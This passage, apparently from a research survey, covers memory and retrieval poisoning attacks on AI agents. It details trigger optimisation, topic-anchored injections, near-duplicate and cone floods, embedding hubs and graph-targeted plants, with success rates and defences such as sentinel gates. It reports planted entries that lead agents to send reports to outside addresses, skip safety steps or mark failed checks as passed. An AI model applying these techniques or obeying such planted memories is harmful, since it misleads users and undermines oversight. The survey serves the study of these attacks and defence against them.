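The other two objectives concern retrieval. One, $L_{\text{conc}}$, is AgentPoison's compactness goal with squared distances. The other keeps the resulting cluster away from the centres $c_1, \ldots, c_N$ of the ordinary entries:

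$$L_{\text{iso}}(t) = \frac{1}{BN} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; \delta - \lVert E(T(t, s_i)) - c_n \rVert\big).$$

AgentPoison rewards any extra distance from ordinary entries. Here the reward stops increasing once a text is at least $\delta$ from a centre, so the search can improve the cluster instead.

The search starts from a plausible name and changes one token at a time. The name recogniser supplies a shortlist of replacements that look like parts of a name, and the search keeps the one with the lowest weighted sum of $L_{\text{conc}}$ and $L_{\text{iso}}$. The attacker runs the search on their own embedding model and relies on the trigger also working on the victim's.

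### What each part contributes

The researchers optimised the trigger only on conversations with personal assistants, yet it worked almost as well on the medical and financial agents. Accuracy on questions without the trigger never fell by more than four percentage points. They then removed one part of the attack at a time, using Mem0:

| Part removed | Trigger and payload stored | Planted entry ranked first | Attack succeeded |
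|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94–98% | 94–98% | 91–95% |
| Connecting sentence | 49–58% | 0% | 0% |
| Resemblance to a name | 82–92% | 40–72% | 36–68% |
| Compact cluster | 93–97% | 24–56% | 21–54% |
| Separation from ordinary entries | 92–98% | 33–78% | 32–75% |

The connecting sentence matters most. For the personal assistant, the same trigger without that sentence succeeded 91% of the time in a verbatim store but never in Mem0. Even when the pair is stored in one entry, the search may not return that entry first. Without the compact cluster, Mem0 stored almost everything, but the search returned the planted entry first for only about a quarter to a half of triggered queries.

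Triggers of three tokens worked best. Single-token triggers were still stored at a high rate but retrieved poorly, presumably because one token has too little influence on the embedding of a whole sentence. With four or five tokens, storage and retrieval both declined. The failed cases showed that the extractor paraphrased or shortened long triggers more often, so they no longer matched the query. Names of people, places and organisations all worked better than a trigger that didn't resemble a name. The extractor tended to treat the words of such a trigger as loosely connected and make them more fluent, for instance by inserting a conjunction.

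Routine memory upkeep did little to remove the planted entry. After 40 rounds of harmless conversation, the attack still succeeded 92% of the time when the system merged and summarised memories, 95% when it updated them and 90% when it forgot some. Summarising did more harm to ordinary memories, as accuracy on untriggered questions fell from 93% after ten rounds to 81% after 40. Retrieval stayed above 95% when the number of ordinary entries increased to 7,000.

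All these tests searched by embedding alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that their triggers may transfer less well to systems that also use keyword search. But keyword search could also help the triggers, because BM25 gives a rare word a large weight if the entry preserves it exactly, and name-like triggers are designed to be preserved that way. This matters for Mem0 in particular, since its configuration in *MemoryDojo* combined embeddings with BM25 and a search for named entities.

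### When the agent itself decides what to store

In the tests above, the memory system selected what to store, and the agent's language model only used the results. In this setup, the attack succeeded for 82 to 95% of triggered queries on seven models, including 88% on Claude Opus 4.6.

Wang and colleagues also attacked Hermes Agent, a popular open-source agent in which the same model answers questions and decides what goes into long-term memory. They presented a harmful medical recommendation, together with the trigger, as the user's own preference, then opened a new session and asked medical questions containing the trigger. The attack's success rate was 100% with Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5, 96% with GPT-4o, 84% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71% with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6.

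Most of that gap came from the storage step. Claude stored the planted preference in 20% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 83%. The researchers conclude that safety alignment, the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, helps more when the model decides what to remember than when it answers from stored memories. This is plausible, because a model that reads the original message can judge the request as a whole, while a model that later receives the rewritten fact has little reason to doubt it.

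The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, though, because the two tests used different software, and the one with Hermes presented harmful medical advice as a preference, which may have been unusually easy to recognise. Claude was also more resistant after storage. With 20% of entries stored and an attack success rate of 12%, about 60% of the stored entries had their effect, compared with about 96% in the earlier test. Other recent models benefited much less from making the decision themselves. Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar difference between developers when they planted false memories without triggers, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 storing far fewer than GPT-5.5. The result may therefore reflect how particular models treat requests to remember something more than a general effect of alignment.

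### Topics instead of rare tokens

An attacker can avoid the problem of preserving a trigger by not using one. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plants entries that match a whole topic, such as health or finance. Each entry has an anchor and a command. The anchor is a long passage full of the topic's common terms and subtopics, which moves the entry's embedding towards the centre of the topic and helps it match keywords. The command is a short sequence of tokens optimised to make the assistant's language model give a fixed reply, wherever the entry appears in the context.

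They tested this mainly on MemoryOS, which stores exchanges between user and assistant and groups them by topic. The assistant ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers planted one exchange for each of 19 topics and let the memory fill with conversations on other subjects. The search returned the planted exchange for 61% of the first questions on its topic and for 35% over the first 50. It returned an ordinary paragraph about the topic for 58% of the first questions, but for only 9% over 50 questions. When the planted exchange was in the model's context, the model gave the attacker's reply 77% of the time. Across all topic questions, it gave that reply 36% of the time.

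These rates are well below MemPoison's, but nobody has to insert a trigger into the victim's query. Three standard tools for detecting injected instructions, applied to the retrieved exchanges, only reduced the overall success rate from 36% to between 27% and 30%. A filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability stopped the attack, but it also rejected 72% of legitimate exchanges.

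Rewriting should damage the command more than the anchor. The anchor consists of subject matter that an extractor tries to keep, whereas the command depends on an exact sequence of tokens that means little to a reader. Gowda's test supports the claim about the anchor. Retrieval of a template-based version of the attack fell only from 7% in a verbatim store to 5% in Mem0, although a rate that starts at 7% has little room to fall. The test didn't measure whether a command survived. Tian and colleagues designed their command for memories that keep the original text and leave systems that rewrite heavily to future work.

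### Payloads that survive a paraphrase

Extraction is less of a threat to a payload that still works when reworded. *MemoryDojo* tested such payloads, written as instructions to the agent, on five memory systems. An attacker added one instruction to a tool's output during the first session, and the agent then continued with ordinary tasks. The researchers counted the payload as stored if at least part of its meaning survived.

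With GPT-5.6 Luna running both the agent and the memory, Mem0 stored a plain instruction in 61% of runs, and the other four systems stored it in 98 to 99%. The researchers then had another model revise the instruction over several rounds, giving it a description of each memory system and feedback on whether earlier versions had failed at storage, at retrieval or in the agent's behaviour. Mem0 stored the revised instructions in 77% of runs. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 21% of later tasks with Mem0, up from 8%, and in 44% with A-Mem, up from 21%.

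These tests contained no rare-token triggers, so they can't confirm MemPoison's 91 to 95% on Mem0. They do support the view that Mem0's extraction removes more than A-Mem's, and that an attacker who knows how a memory writes its entries can recover part of what is lost. Mem0's protection also varied with the language model. Mem0 stored the same revised instructions in 71% of runs with GPT-5.4 mini, 91% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 94% with GLM-5.3-Flash. The 0% that Gowda measured for AgentPoison therefore depends on more than the software itself.

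A memory can also store a payload intact but fail to return it later. Graphiti, which builds a graph of facts from each session, stored the plain instruction in 98% of runs but returned it for only 33% of later tasks. Its search returns short facts about how things are related. In one banking run the researchers inspected, those facts left out the instruction, although the stored session contained it word for word.

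Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) used the name *MemPoison* for an unrelated benchmark of 1,227 cases. They tested ten language models with memories that store intact passages, separate facts or layered summaries. Intact passages were the most vulnerable and separate facts the least, which they attributed to the extractor breaking up the malicious content. The protection was far from complete. Without any defence, the attacks changed the agent's behaviour in 63% of cases, averaged over all three kinds of memory.

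The most successful attacks in this benchmark stayed dormant until an ordinary situation arose. One example is a stored rule to send a copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address. It contains no odd tokens, and an extractor is likely to keep the condition with the instruction because the sentence makes sense only as a whole. Such attacks succeeded in 77% of cases, compared with 45% for a single openly false record. Checking new records for consistency with existing memories before storing them reduced these rates to 28% and 5%. Relying on an ordinary situation makes the trigger more robust, but the attacker has to wait for that situation to occur and can't choose an arbitrary word to set off the payload.

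Gao and colleagues also deliberately split some payloads across several harmless-looking records, much as an extractor unintentionally splits a plain trigger. Without a defence, 52% of these attacks succeeded. With checks at storage, 39% of the cases failed because the search didn't return all the pieces, but when it returned them all, they still caused the harmful answer 84% of the time. Splitting an entry therefore protects a memory only when the search misses part of it, which is less likely with a larger $k$.

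## Near-duplicate flooding: filling the results for one query

Flooding needs enough near-duplicates to fill most or all of the top-k places for a query, whereas a trigger attack can succeed with a single well-placed entry. The query needs no trigger word, so the victim only has to ask roughly the question the attacker expected. In the shared workplace assistant, an attacker could target the finance team's weekly question about which account to use to pay Norland Paper.

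### From exact copies to a cone

The crudest flood consists of exact copies of one text. They all have the same embedding, so if one clears the entry bar, all of them do. A store that refuses repeated text stops this flood, but light rewording gets past such a check. Changing one word in a sentence of ten different words leaves nine shared words out of eleven in total, an overlap of 0.82. (Computer scientists call this measure the Jaccard index.)

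Paraphrases share far fewer words but still have similar embeddings. For each of 2,982 questions, Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, had a language model write six passages meant to support the same false answer. The average overlap between two passages from the same group was only 0.32. Yet in a sample of these groups, a filter that looks for embedding similarities of at least 0.95 flagged 86% of the groups.

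The loosest kind of flood is a cone of related texts around one query. For Norland, it might include a forged letter from the supplier, a colleague's reminder about the new account and a note about a payment that bounced. Each text is close to the clerk's question but less close to the others, so the term "near-duplicate" fits less well as the cone widens.

### Outvoted, then pushed out

For the clerk's question, $k = 5$ and the two entries with the correct account number have similarities of 0.83 and 0.79. Suppose an attacker stores $m$ entries with a false account number, each with a similarity of 0.90. These outrank every genuine entry, so they fill $\min(m, k)$ of the $k$ results.

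| Planted entries | Genuine entries retrieved | Entries with the false account | Entries with the correct account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

With three planted entries, the false account outnumbers the correct one, but the model can still read both. Five planted entries push the correct account out of the results, so the model has no sign of a disagreement.

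A weaker flood can outvote the correct account without pushing it out of the results. If $g$ genuine entries are more similar to the query than the planted ones, only $k - g$ places are left, and the planted entries fill $\min(m, k - g)$ of them. Planted entries with a similarity of 0.77 rank below both correct entries. They can fill the other three places and outvote the correct account by three to two, but storing a hundred more would not push it out.

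Flooding can therefore displace true evidence and make one attacker's claim look like agreement among several sources. Displacement depends only on the search, but false agreement also depends on how the model treats repetition.

### The cone attack

Pathak and Sharma tested displacement on a store of 100,000 documents about finance, medicine and science, with $k = 10$. Their store had a filter that rejects any document similar to too many unrelated queries. The attack starts from the target query's embedding and, where necessary, shifts it slightly so that the planted entries pass this filter. If $b$ is the resulting direction, each planted entry points in the direction

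$$b + \delta g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is a random direction at right angles to $b$ and $\delta$ sets the width of the cone. An entry's similarity to the centre of the cone is $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. Random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so two entries have a similarity of about $1/(1+\delta^2)$. In the table, these formulas give the two similarities, and the last column is what Pathak and Sharma measured in one run.

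| Width $\delta$ | Similarity to the centre | Similarity between two entries | Entries similar enough for the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 100% |
| 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 100% |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 99% |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 67% |

The attacker can spread the planted entries widely, because the entry bar for these queries was about 0.68. Even at a width of 0.70, nearly every planted entry clears the bar, although two planted entries are no more alike than many pairs of legitimate texts on one subject. A wide cone is harder to recognise as a flood, and Pathak and Sharma prove a limit on what any filter that sees only the stored embeddings can do about this.

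With a narrow cone, whose entries had a similarity of about 0.98 to the query, one, three and five planted entries took one, three and five places respectively, and ten took 9.96 on average. These figures count planted entries that exceed the original cutoff, so they could overstate the result if some genuine documents ranked higher. In a test on a working search index, which avoids this problem, the attacker held 9.9 of the ten results returned. When the researchers searched for token strings to match the planted directions, ten strings took 9.2 places.

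The full attack used ordinary text that combined the query's own words with a false claim. Ten of these documents filled all ten search results. The language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then gave the planted claim for 88% of target queries, compared with 0% without the attack.

The claim gave a made-up code as the correct answer. No other document contained the code, so the 0% was guaranteed. The 88% shows that a small model from 2024 usually repeats even a meaningless answer when all ten retrieved texts give it. A plausible falsehood might be easier to believe, but it would also have to compete with what the model learned in training.

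### Why a larger store doesn't help

Ten planted documents would also be enough in a store of ten million, provided the extra documents are about other things, because only entries close to the query affect the similarity score needed to be retrieved. Documents on the same subject could compete, but they would have to repeat the question almost word for word to displace entries with a similarity of 0.98. Pathak and Sharma didn't test stores of increasing size, so this conclusion is based on the geometry.

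The number of entries the attacker must insert grows with $k$ and with the number of questions they want to control. Flooding 100 unrelated questions at $k = 10$ takes about 1,000 entries, which would be 1% of the store in their experiment.

Pathak and Sharma compare the attack to a Sybil attack, a term Douceur introduced in 2002 for one participant in a network posing as many. Each planted document looks unremarkable, and the attacker can add the documents slowly from different accounts to avoid per-user upload limits. But a single account is enough against a plain memory, which ranks entries without counting their authors. The attacker needs false identities only if the store limits or compares what each author contributes.

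### When repetition looks like agreement

Several entries that make the same claim are stronger evidence than one only if they have some independent basis. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, expresses this with information theory. Let $\Theta$ be the fact in question, $R$ the reports already received and $Z$ a new one. The new report is an "epistemic Sybil" if

$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0,$$

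which means that someone who already has $R$ learns nothing more about $\Theta$ from $Z$. Wording plays no part in the definition, and neither does intent. If the finance team copied Norland's account number from the supplier form into its note, the two correct entries in the example are one piece of evidence stored twice.

Bara had a language model write up to 32 reports on the same document and combined them with a formula that treated them as independent. The range the formula gave contained the true value in 94.0% of cases with one report, but in only 26.3% with 32. Exact copies would have much the same effect, because treating 32 copies as independent narrows a 95% range by a factor of $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7, so it contains the true value only about 27% of the time.

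Language models don't apply such a formula, so whether they make the same mistake has to be tested. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about a fictional person, place or product and had them choose between the two answers. The models normally preferred a table from a government agency to one from a social media user. When the social media table appeared twice, under two different user names, their preference shifted towards it by an average of 34 percentage points, and all 13 favoured it.

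Two further conditions showed that repeating the text had a much larger effect than adding a source. When both user names appeared above a single table, the shift was 6 points, and the models kept their preference for the government. When the table appeared twice under the same user name, the shift was 30 points. Telling the models to judge the sources and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original preference.

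Paraphrases can also change a model's answer more often than separate evidence does. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) asked models controversial yes/no questions, then showed them up to ten texts opposing their initial answer, either different web passages or paraphrases of one passage. Gemini 2.5 changed its answer in 63.7% of cases with different passages and 75.6% with paraphrases. The three other models showed the same pattern, with gaps of 6 to 9 points.

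For Llama 3.1 70B, different passages worked better than paraphrases when there were only one or two, but paraphrases worked better as the number grew. Part of the gap may reflect quality, since GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and the other passages came straight from the web. Repetition also had less effect when the model started with one text on each side. An attacker who floods the results and displaces all the genuine entries therefore also removes the opposing evidence that would make a model more resistant to repetition.

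Lee and Kim gave Qwen2.5-72B ten passages per question, of which six were planted, two supported the correct answer and two were filler. In one version the six planted passages were practically identical, and in the other they were paraphrases.

| Model's response | Six near-identical copies | Six paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
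| Another wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

Identical copies reduced accuracy as much as paraphrases did but rarely produced the answer the attacker wanted. This seems to contradict the results of Schuster and colleagues, whose repeated tables were also identical. The results may differ because Schuster and colleagues' main test allowed only two answers, so any loss of confidence in one benefited the other, whereas Lee and Kim's model could decline to answer or say something else.

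The comparison used one model and 500 questions. In a manual check of 100 planted groups from the full benchmark, only 76 met the strict standard for supporting the false answer. Still, the result suggests that an attacker who wants a particular false answer would do better to vary the wording, while crude copies may be enough to make the assistant useless on a subject.

These three experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle repetition better. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) points to the same weakness in agents that share message boards, a setting closer to a shared memory. Hostile agents repeatedly and falsely claimed that somebody was travelling all week and couldn't attend a meeting. The researchers took 220 cases in which other agents had believed this and asked them again. The agents gave the false answer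 58% of the time when they had the complete conversation, and 2% of the time after the researchers removed selected messages that repeated the claim. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because removing the messages may also have removed the claim itself.

An attacker can also write the agreement into the entries themselves. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes forged log entries that each claim a number of earlier runs finished without problems. That number is the count of forgeries already in the store, so it rises with every round. One forged entry might not persuade an agent to skip a safety step, but a record of 15 trouble-free runs looks like an established practice. Once the forgeries are in the majority, they can also defeat a defence that flags entries that disagree with the majority.

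### How many entries for how many places

The attacker usually doesn't know $k$. Wang and colleagues planted five entries and varied $k$. As $k$ grew, the search became almost certain to return at least one planted entry, whichever attack they used, but the success rate of the weaker attacks peaked at about $k = 5$ and then declined.

The increase at small $k$ suggests that these planted entries often failed to rank first, so a search that returns only one or two entries could miss them. Once all five are in the results, every additional result is genuine. The planted share is then $5/k$, or half at $k = 10$ and a quarter at $k = 20$, and the model has more genuine material to rely on.

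MemPoison succeeded for every triggered query at every value of $k$ tested, so the return of genuine entries to the results made no difference. This may be because its entries explicitly connect the payload to the trigger in the query, which makes them look more relevant than anything else in the results. Dilution seems to help mainly against planted entries without this advantage.

For the clerk's question, raising $k$ from five to ten would bring back both correct entries, but the five planted ones would still outnumber them. The attacker would need ten entries to push them out again. For each extra place, the attacker has to plant one more entry, and the assistant has to process a longer context for every query it answers.

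In another test, the researchers planted one to four entries among 8,000 genuine ones. MemPoison's retrieval rate was high with one entry and reached 100% with two. AgentPoison and the conversational attack of Dong and colleagues needed more entries to reach similar rates. The conversational attack also lowered the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions, from about 50% with one planted entry to below 20% with four. Extra entries help an attacker stay hidden only if they are close to the target query and far from everything else.

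PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2024, had already planted five passages for each target question. According to Lee and Kim, Zou and colleagues reported success rates above 90% with Google's PaLM 2 model. In one version of the attack, a language model wrote the passages, so their wording varied somewhat by chance, whereas Lee and Kim enforce the variation.

### Floods without an attacker, and attacks without a flood

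An agent can flood its own memory with near-duplicates. In *Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026), a user planning a trip told an agent five lasting requirements, such as being vegetarian, and later asked for a list of them. The agent could see only the last four messages, so it had to rely on what it had saved. It couldn't see its earlier saves either, and it stored the same requirement up to four times in different words. To answer, the agent searched its memory once, with $k = 8$.

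Across four models of the GPT-5 family, the agents recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 of the five requirements on average. The store never lost anything, but extra copies took two to five of the eight places in the results in every run, and sometimes a stored requirement was missing from the results. All 18 omissions occurred in runs where the store had grown to between 11 and 17 entries.

Khan and Lipizzi then added a check that silently skipped a new entry if its similarity to an existing one was at least 0.70. The averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0. The check blocked 109 saves, none of which contained a new requirement. It missed some duplicates because the embedding model gave a low similarity score to two sentences that differed only in calling the person "user" or "traveler".

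The worst of these runs count as flooding under the definition above because near-duplicates took most of the places in the results, and the other runs come close. Like the definition of trigger sensitivity, this one describes an effect on the search, regardless of intent. The copies were all true and supported no false claim, so the only harm was that they displaced other results.

By contrast, *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes a deliberate attack that takes a large share of the results without near-duplicates. The attack targeted a data-analysis agent that looks up its past successes before starting a task. The agent ran code from a document, and the code wrote 110 supposed experiences into the agent's memory. Of these, 100 described sound practice and ten recommended dangerous shortcuts, such as marking a failed check as passed. The agent combined the top three entries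 from a keyword search with the top three from an embedding search.

Over 12 test queries, the agent retrieved 48 entries, of which 23 were planted. The ten planted entries made up 9% of the memory but supplied 47.9% of the results. Each dealt with a different task, however, and the agent retrieved only four entries per query on average, about two of them planted. The attack therefore spread a few entries over many queries instead of concentrating many on one, as a flood does. The figures are also weak evidence of danger in practice, because the researchers wrote the 12 queries themselves, on tasks much like those in the planted entries. They measured only what the agent retrieved and did not report how often it followed the bad advice.

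*MemIncept*, an attack presented at ICML 2026, is harder to classify. It creates a set of harmless-looking requests whose stored records mislead the agent only in combination. A search program adjusts the set so that the records jointly lead to the attacker's outcome and each one stays close to the queries that victims are likely to ask. The records can appear together in the results for one query, as in a flood, but each can contribute something different.

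Such records can be quite unlike each other. If two entries each have a similarity of $s$ to a query, their similarity to one another must be at least $2s^2 - 1$. At $s = 0.98$ the minimum is 0.92, so entries that match a query almost perfectly must be near-duplicates. At $s = 0.77$ the minimum is only 0.19, and at a threshold of 0.68 it is slightly below zero. A set of entries can therefore fill every place in a query's results while looking like unrelated notes, and a duplicate check like Khan and Lipizzi's would let all of them through.

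## Hubs and central clusters that surface for many queries

Five planted entries can control the answer to the clerk's question about Norland Paper, but they have no effect on a question about travel expenses. An attacker who wants to influence many unrelated answers could build a separate flood for each question or plant a hub, which is an entry that ranks highly for many questions.

### Counting appearances

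For a set of queries $Q$, an entry's hubness is the number of queries that return it, meaning those for which its rank $r(q, m)$ is $k$ or better:

$$N_k(m) = \left|\{\, q \in Q : r(q, m) \le k \,\}\right|.$$

Each query returns $k$ entries, so the counts of all $n$ entries add up to $k|Q|$ and the average count is $k|Q|/n$. In a store of 10,000 entries with $k = 5$, a sample of 1,000 queries gives an average of 0.5. An entry that appears for 100 of those queries is clearly a hub.

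Hubs also form without an attacker. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted how often each point in a dataset was among the nearest neighbours of the others. As the number of dimensions grew, the counts became more uneven, and a few points became near neighbours of very many others. They concluded that this is an inherent property of high-dimensional data.

Hubs form because entries near the centre are closer, on average, to the other entries. Suppose entries scatter around a centre at an average squared distance of $V$. An entry at squared distance $r^2$ from the centre is then at an average squared distance of $r^2 + V$ from the others. This average is $2V$ for a typical entry, with $r^2 = V$, and $V$ for an entry exactly at the centre, so the central entry's root-mean-square distance to the others is about 29% shorter.

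In two dimensions, being near the centre hardly helps an entry, because most points have some neighbour much closer than the centre. In hundreds of dimensions, the differences average out and nearly all pairs of points are about equally far apart, so being slightly closer to every query can decide the ranking. For the same reason, almost every entry lies at about the same distance from the centre, leaving the centre nearly empty. Natural hubs are only slightly more central than other entries, but an attacker can try to place an entry at the centre.

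### One image for 21,000 captions

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, created a hub in image search. Their models placed images and text in one embedding space, so a caption could retrieve a matching image. The researchers averaged the embeddings of 100 random captions, then adjusted the pixels of an ordinary image, by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255, until its embedding was close to that average.

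Researchers added an image crafted to act as a hub to a collection of 5,000 images, then searched the collection with 25,000 captions. With ImageBind, the crafted image was the top result for 21,136 captions, while the strongest natural hub was the top result for 102.

The sizes of the similarities explain why this works. If embeddings of length 1 have an average similarity of $a$ to one another, the direction of their centre has an average similarity of about $\sqrt{a}$ to them. The captions had an average similarity of 0.219 to one another, which gives about 0.47 for the centre, close to the measured 0.454. The altered images reached 0.392, which was enough because images had an average similarity of only 0.311 to their own correct captions.

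However, a single hub takes up only one result per query. The share of captions whose correct image ranked first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share with the correct image in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. A system that reads ten results would usually still receive the correct image along with the hub.

The attack also depends on knowing the embedding model. Hubs built on other models ranked first for about 76% of captions when one of those models was closely related to the target model, and for at most 0.2% when none was. The researchers also tested a hub on an image-to-image search application from the database company Pinecone without knowing the application's exact model. The hub ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%.

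Text stores are harder to attack because queries and entries of the same kind tend to be more similar to each other, which raises the entry bar. Pathak and Sharma measured an average similarity of 0.416 between queries for BGE-large, the text model in the cone experiments. By the formula above, a text at the centre would reach about 0.64, just short of the typical bar of 0.68. It would still enter the results for queries with a lower bar, but covering most of a text store usually takes many planted entries.

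An attacker can also build a hub that targets one subject. Zhang and colleagues grouped the captions into 1,000 clusters by meaning and built hubs for individual clusters. These hubs came first for every caption in their own cluster but for only 8.6% of captions overall. Their narrower reach made them harder to suppress with querybank normalisation, a correction for natural hubs that lowers the scores of items that rank first for a stored sample of typical queries. The correction reduced the general hub's share of first places from 85.1% to zero, but cluster hubs still came first for 95.3% of their target captions.

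### The Black-Hole attack

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, applied the idea to text collections with millions of documents. They call the empty centre a "black hole region". Vectors placed around the centre of the whole collection took about 30% of the top-10 places. They then divided the collection into more than 3,000 clusters and placed vectors at the centre of each. With this method, the share ranged from 30% to 77% across nine combinations of dataset and embedding model.

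Clusters help because the centre's advantage shrinks as a store grows. With more entries, a query is more likely to have one unusually close to it. The researchers prove, for data with a bell-shaped distribution, that the centre beats every stored entry for a typical point if the data vary in enough dimensions. Roughly, the requirement is

$$d_{\text{eff}} \gtrsim \log(n/\delta),$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of dimensions that carry substantial variation, $n$ is the number of entries and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. (The data must also not vary mostly in one direction.) Splitting the store replaces $n$ with the much smaller number of entries in one cluster. On real embeddings in clusters of about 100, the cluster centre was the nearest neighbour for at least 74% of points, whatever the size of the store.

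The abstract describes the attack as injecting "a small number of malicious vectors", but in the main results the injected vectors equal 1% of the collection, or about 88,000 for the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. At 0.1%, the planted vectors took 41% of the places on the most vulnerable dataset and 15 to 17% on the other two.

The attacker must also be able to write vectors. In an ordinary memory, an attacker submits text and the embedding model determines where it goes. Someone who writes vectors directly can put any text at any position, so a phishing link can sit at the centre of a cluster about tax law. Li and colleagues consider four ways to choose the positions:

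| What the attacker can use | Share of top-10 places taken |
|---|---|
| All stored embeddings | 30–77% |
| A tenth of the stored embeddings | 19–62% |
| The same embedding model and public collections of queries | Over 30% on 10 of 14 datasets, up to 98% |
| A public dataset with ready-made embeddings, which the attacker alters and republishes | 71–76% |

Public queries sometimes worked better than the victim's own data because questions resemble other questions more than they resemble documents. Vectors at the centres of question clusters are therefore closer to users' queries.

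The shared workplace assistant computes the embedding of each entry itself, so a colleague posting in a chat channel couldn't carry out this attack. The company would be vulnerable if it imported a dataset together with its embeddings. Recomputing them from the text would remove the planted vectors but take a lot of compute for a large collection.

Where the attack succeeded, it affected answers as well as search results. In a question-answering system built on a poisoned collection, the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on one dataset and from 23.2 to 7.5 on another.

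### Planting documents in a search graph

Many large stores use an HNSW index for approximate search. The index links each entry to some of its near neighbours and arranges the links in layers. A search starts in a sparse upper layer, repeatedly moves to the linked entry most similar to the query, and then descends to a denser layer. In the bottom layer, which contains every entry, the search keeps a list of promising candidates and follows their links. A longer list makes the search more thorough but slower.

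An entry that this walk never reaches can't appear in the results, however similar it is to the query. This didn't weaken the Black-Hole attack, which took 81% of the places with HNSW in the combination where it took 77% under exact search. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found that HNSW did weaken attacks that use text. In a store of one million documents, an earlier attack on whole topics reached 17 percentage points fewer of its known target queries with HNSW than with exact search.

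The researchers then designed an attack for such an index, in which the attacker writes only text and knows neither the future questions nor the structure of the graph. A language model generates 1,500 likely questions on a topic, and a program groups them by meaning. Of the 40 or 60 planted documents, most are "satellites" that each address one small group of questions. Two or four others cover the vocabulary shared by the whole topic, so the index tends to link them to the satellites. Once a search reaches one planted document, it can follow links to the rest. All the documents promote the same product or organisation with the same claim.

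The tests covered eight topics in areas such as health and personal finance, with 5,000 new questions for each. When forty planted documents made up 0.002% of a store of two million Wikipedia documents, at least one of them reached the top five for 72 to 74% of questions, and 26 to 31% of answers promoted the attacker's claim. For real user questions from public datasets, the retrieval rate was 59 to 61%.

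The graph contributed less to the attack's success than the paper's title suggests. With a very short candidate list of 16, removing the linking documents and using satellites alone lowered the retrieval rate by about nine percentage points. Subtracting the small difference that also appeared under exact search left a benefit of almost nine points specific to the graph. That benefit fell below one point with a list of 256, and the main experiments used 128. Most of the attack's success therefore comes from spreading documents across the questions people are likely to ask about a topic, which would also work with other kinds of index.

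### A gate that counts sentinel queries

The filter that the cone attack had to pass is a gate against hubs, which Pathak and Sharma describe in *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026). Before an entry is stored, the gate tests it against $M$ reference queries, called sentinels, using the current entry bar $\tau_j$ for each sentinel $q_j$. The score of a new entry $d$ is the share of sentinels whose top-k it would enter:

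$$h(d) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\cos(d, q_j) > \tau_j\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The gate quarantines entries whose score reaches a threshold, which the researchers set to flag 1% of ordinary documents. With 5,571 sentinels, the threshold was 0.0007, so an entry that reached just four sentinels was quarantined.

In a small invented example, the workplace assistant has six sentinels and quarantines any entry that reaches three of them. An attacker submits a hub and a forged note about Norland's account:

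| Sentinel query | Entry bar | Similarity of the hub | Similarity of the forged note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which account do we use to pay Norland Paper? | 0.68 | **0.70** | **0.90** |
| When is Norland's next delivery? | 0.66 | **0.67** | 0.61 |
| How do I claim travel expenses? | 0.65 | **0.69** | 0.42 |
| Who approves holiday requests? | 0.63 | **0.66** | 0.30 |
| How do guests get on the wifi? | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
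| When is the summer party? | 0.62 | **0.67** | 0.22 |

The bold figures exceed the bar. The hub reaches five sentinels and goes into quarantine, although it is not very similar to any of them. The forged note reaches only one, so the gate admits it, just as it would admit the genuine note from the finance team. Lowering the threshold to one would stop the forgery, but also any genuine entry that answers a sentinel query.

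The gate judges entries one by one, so a cone aimed at this question passes for the same reason. Pathak and Sharma say the gate is not meant to stop attacks on a single query. In their later work on the cone attack, they found that a document placed exactly on the target query passed the gate for 50.6% of queries. It passed more often for unusual queries (60.9%) than for those near the centre of the workload (38.4%), where more sentinels are close by.

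The gate caught every general hub that the researchers placed directly in the embedding space, while flagging 1.1 to 1.2% of ordinary documents. It caught an average of 91% of hubs made from actual strings of tokens, ranging from 79 to 100% over five runs. Checking a document and updating the entry bars added 3.1% to the time needed to store it.

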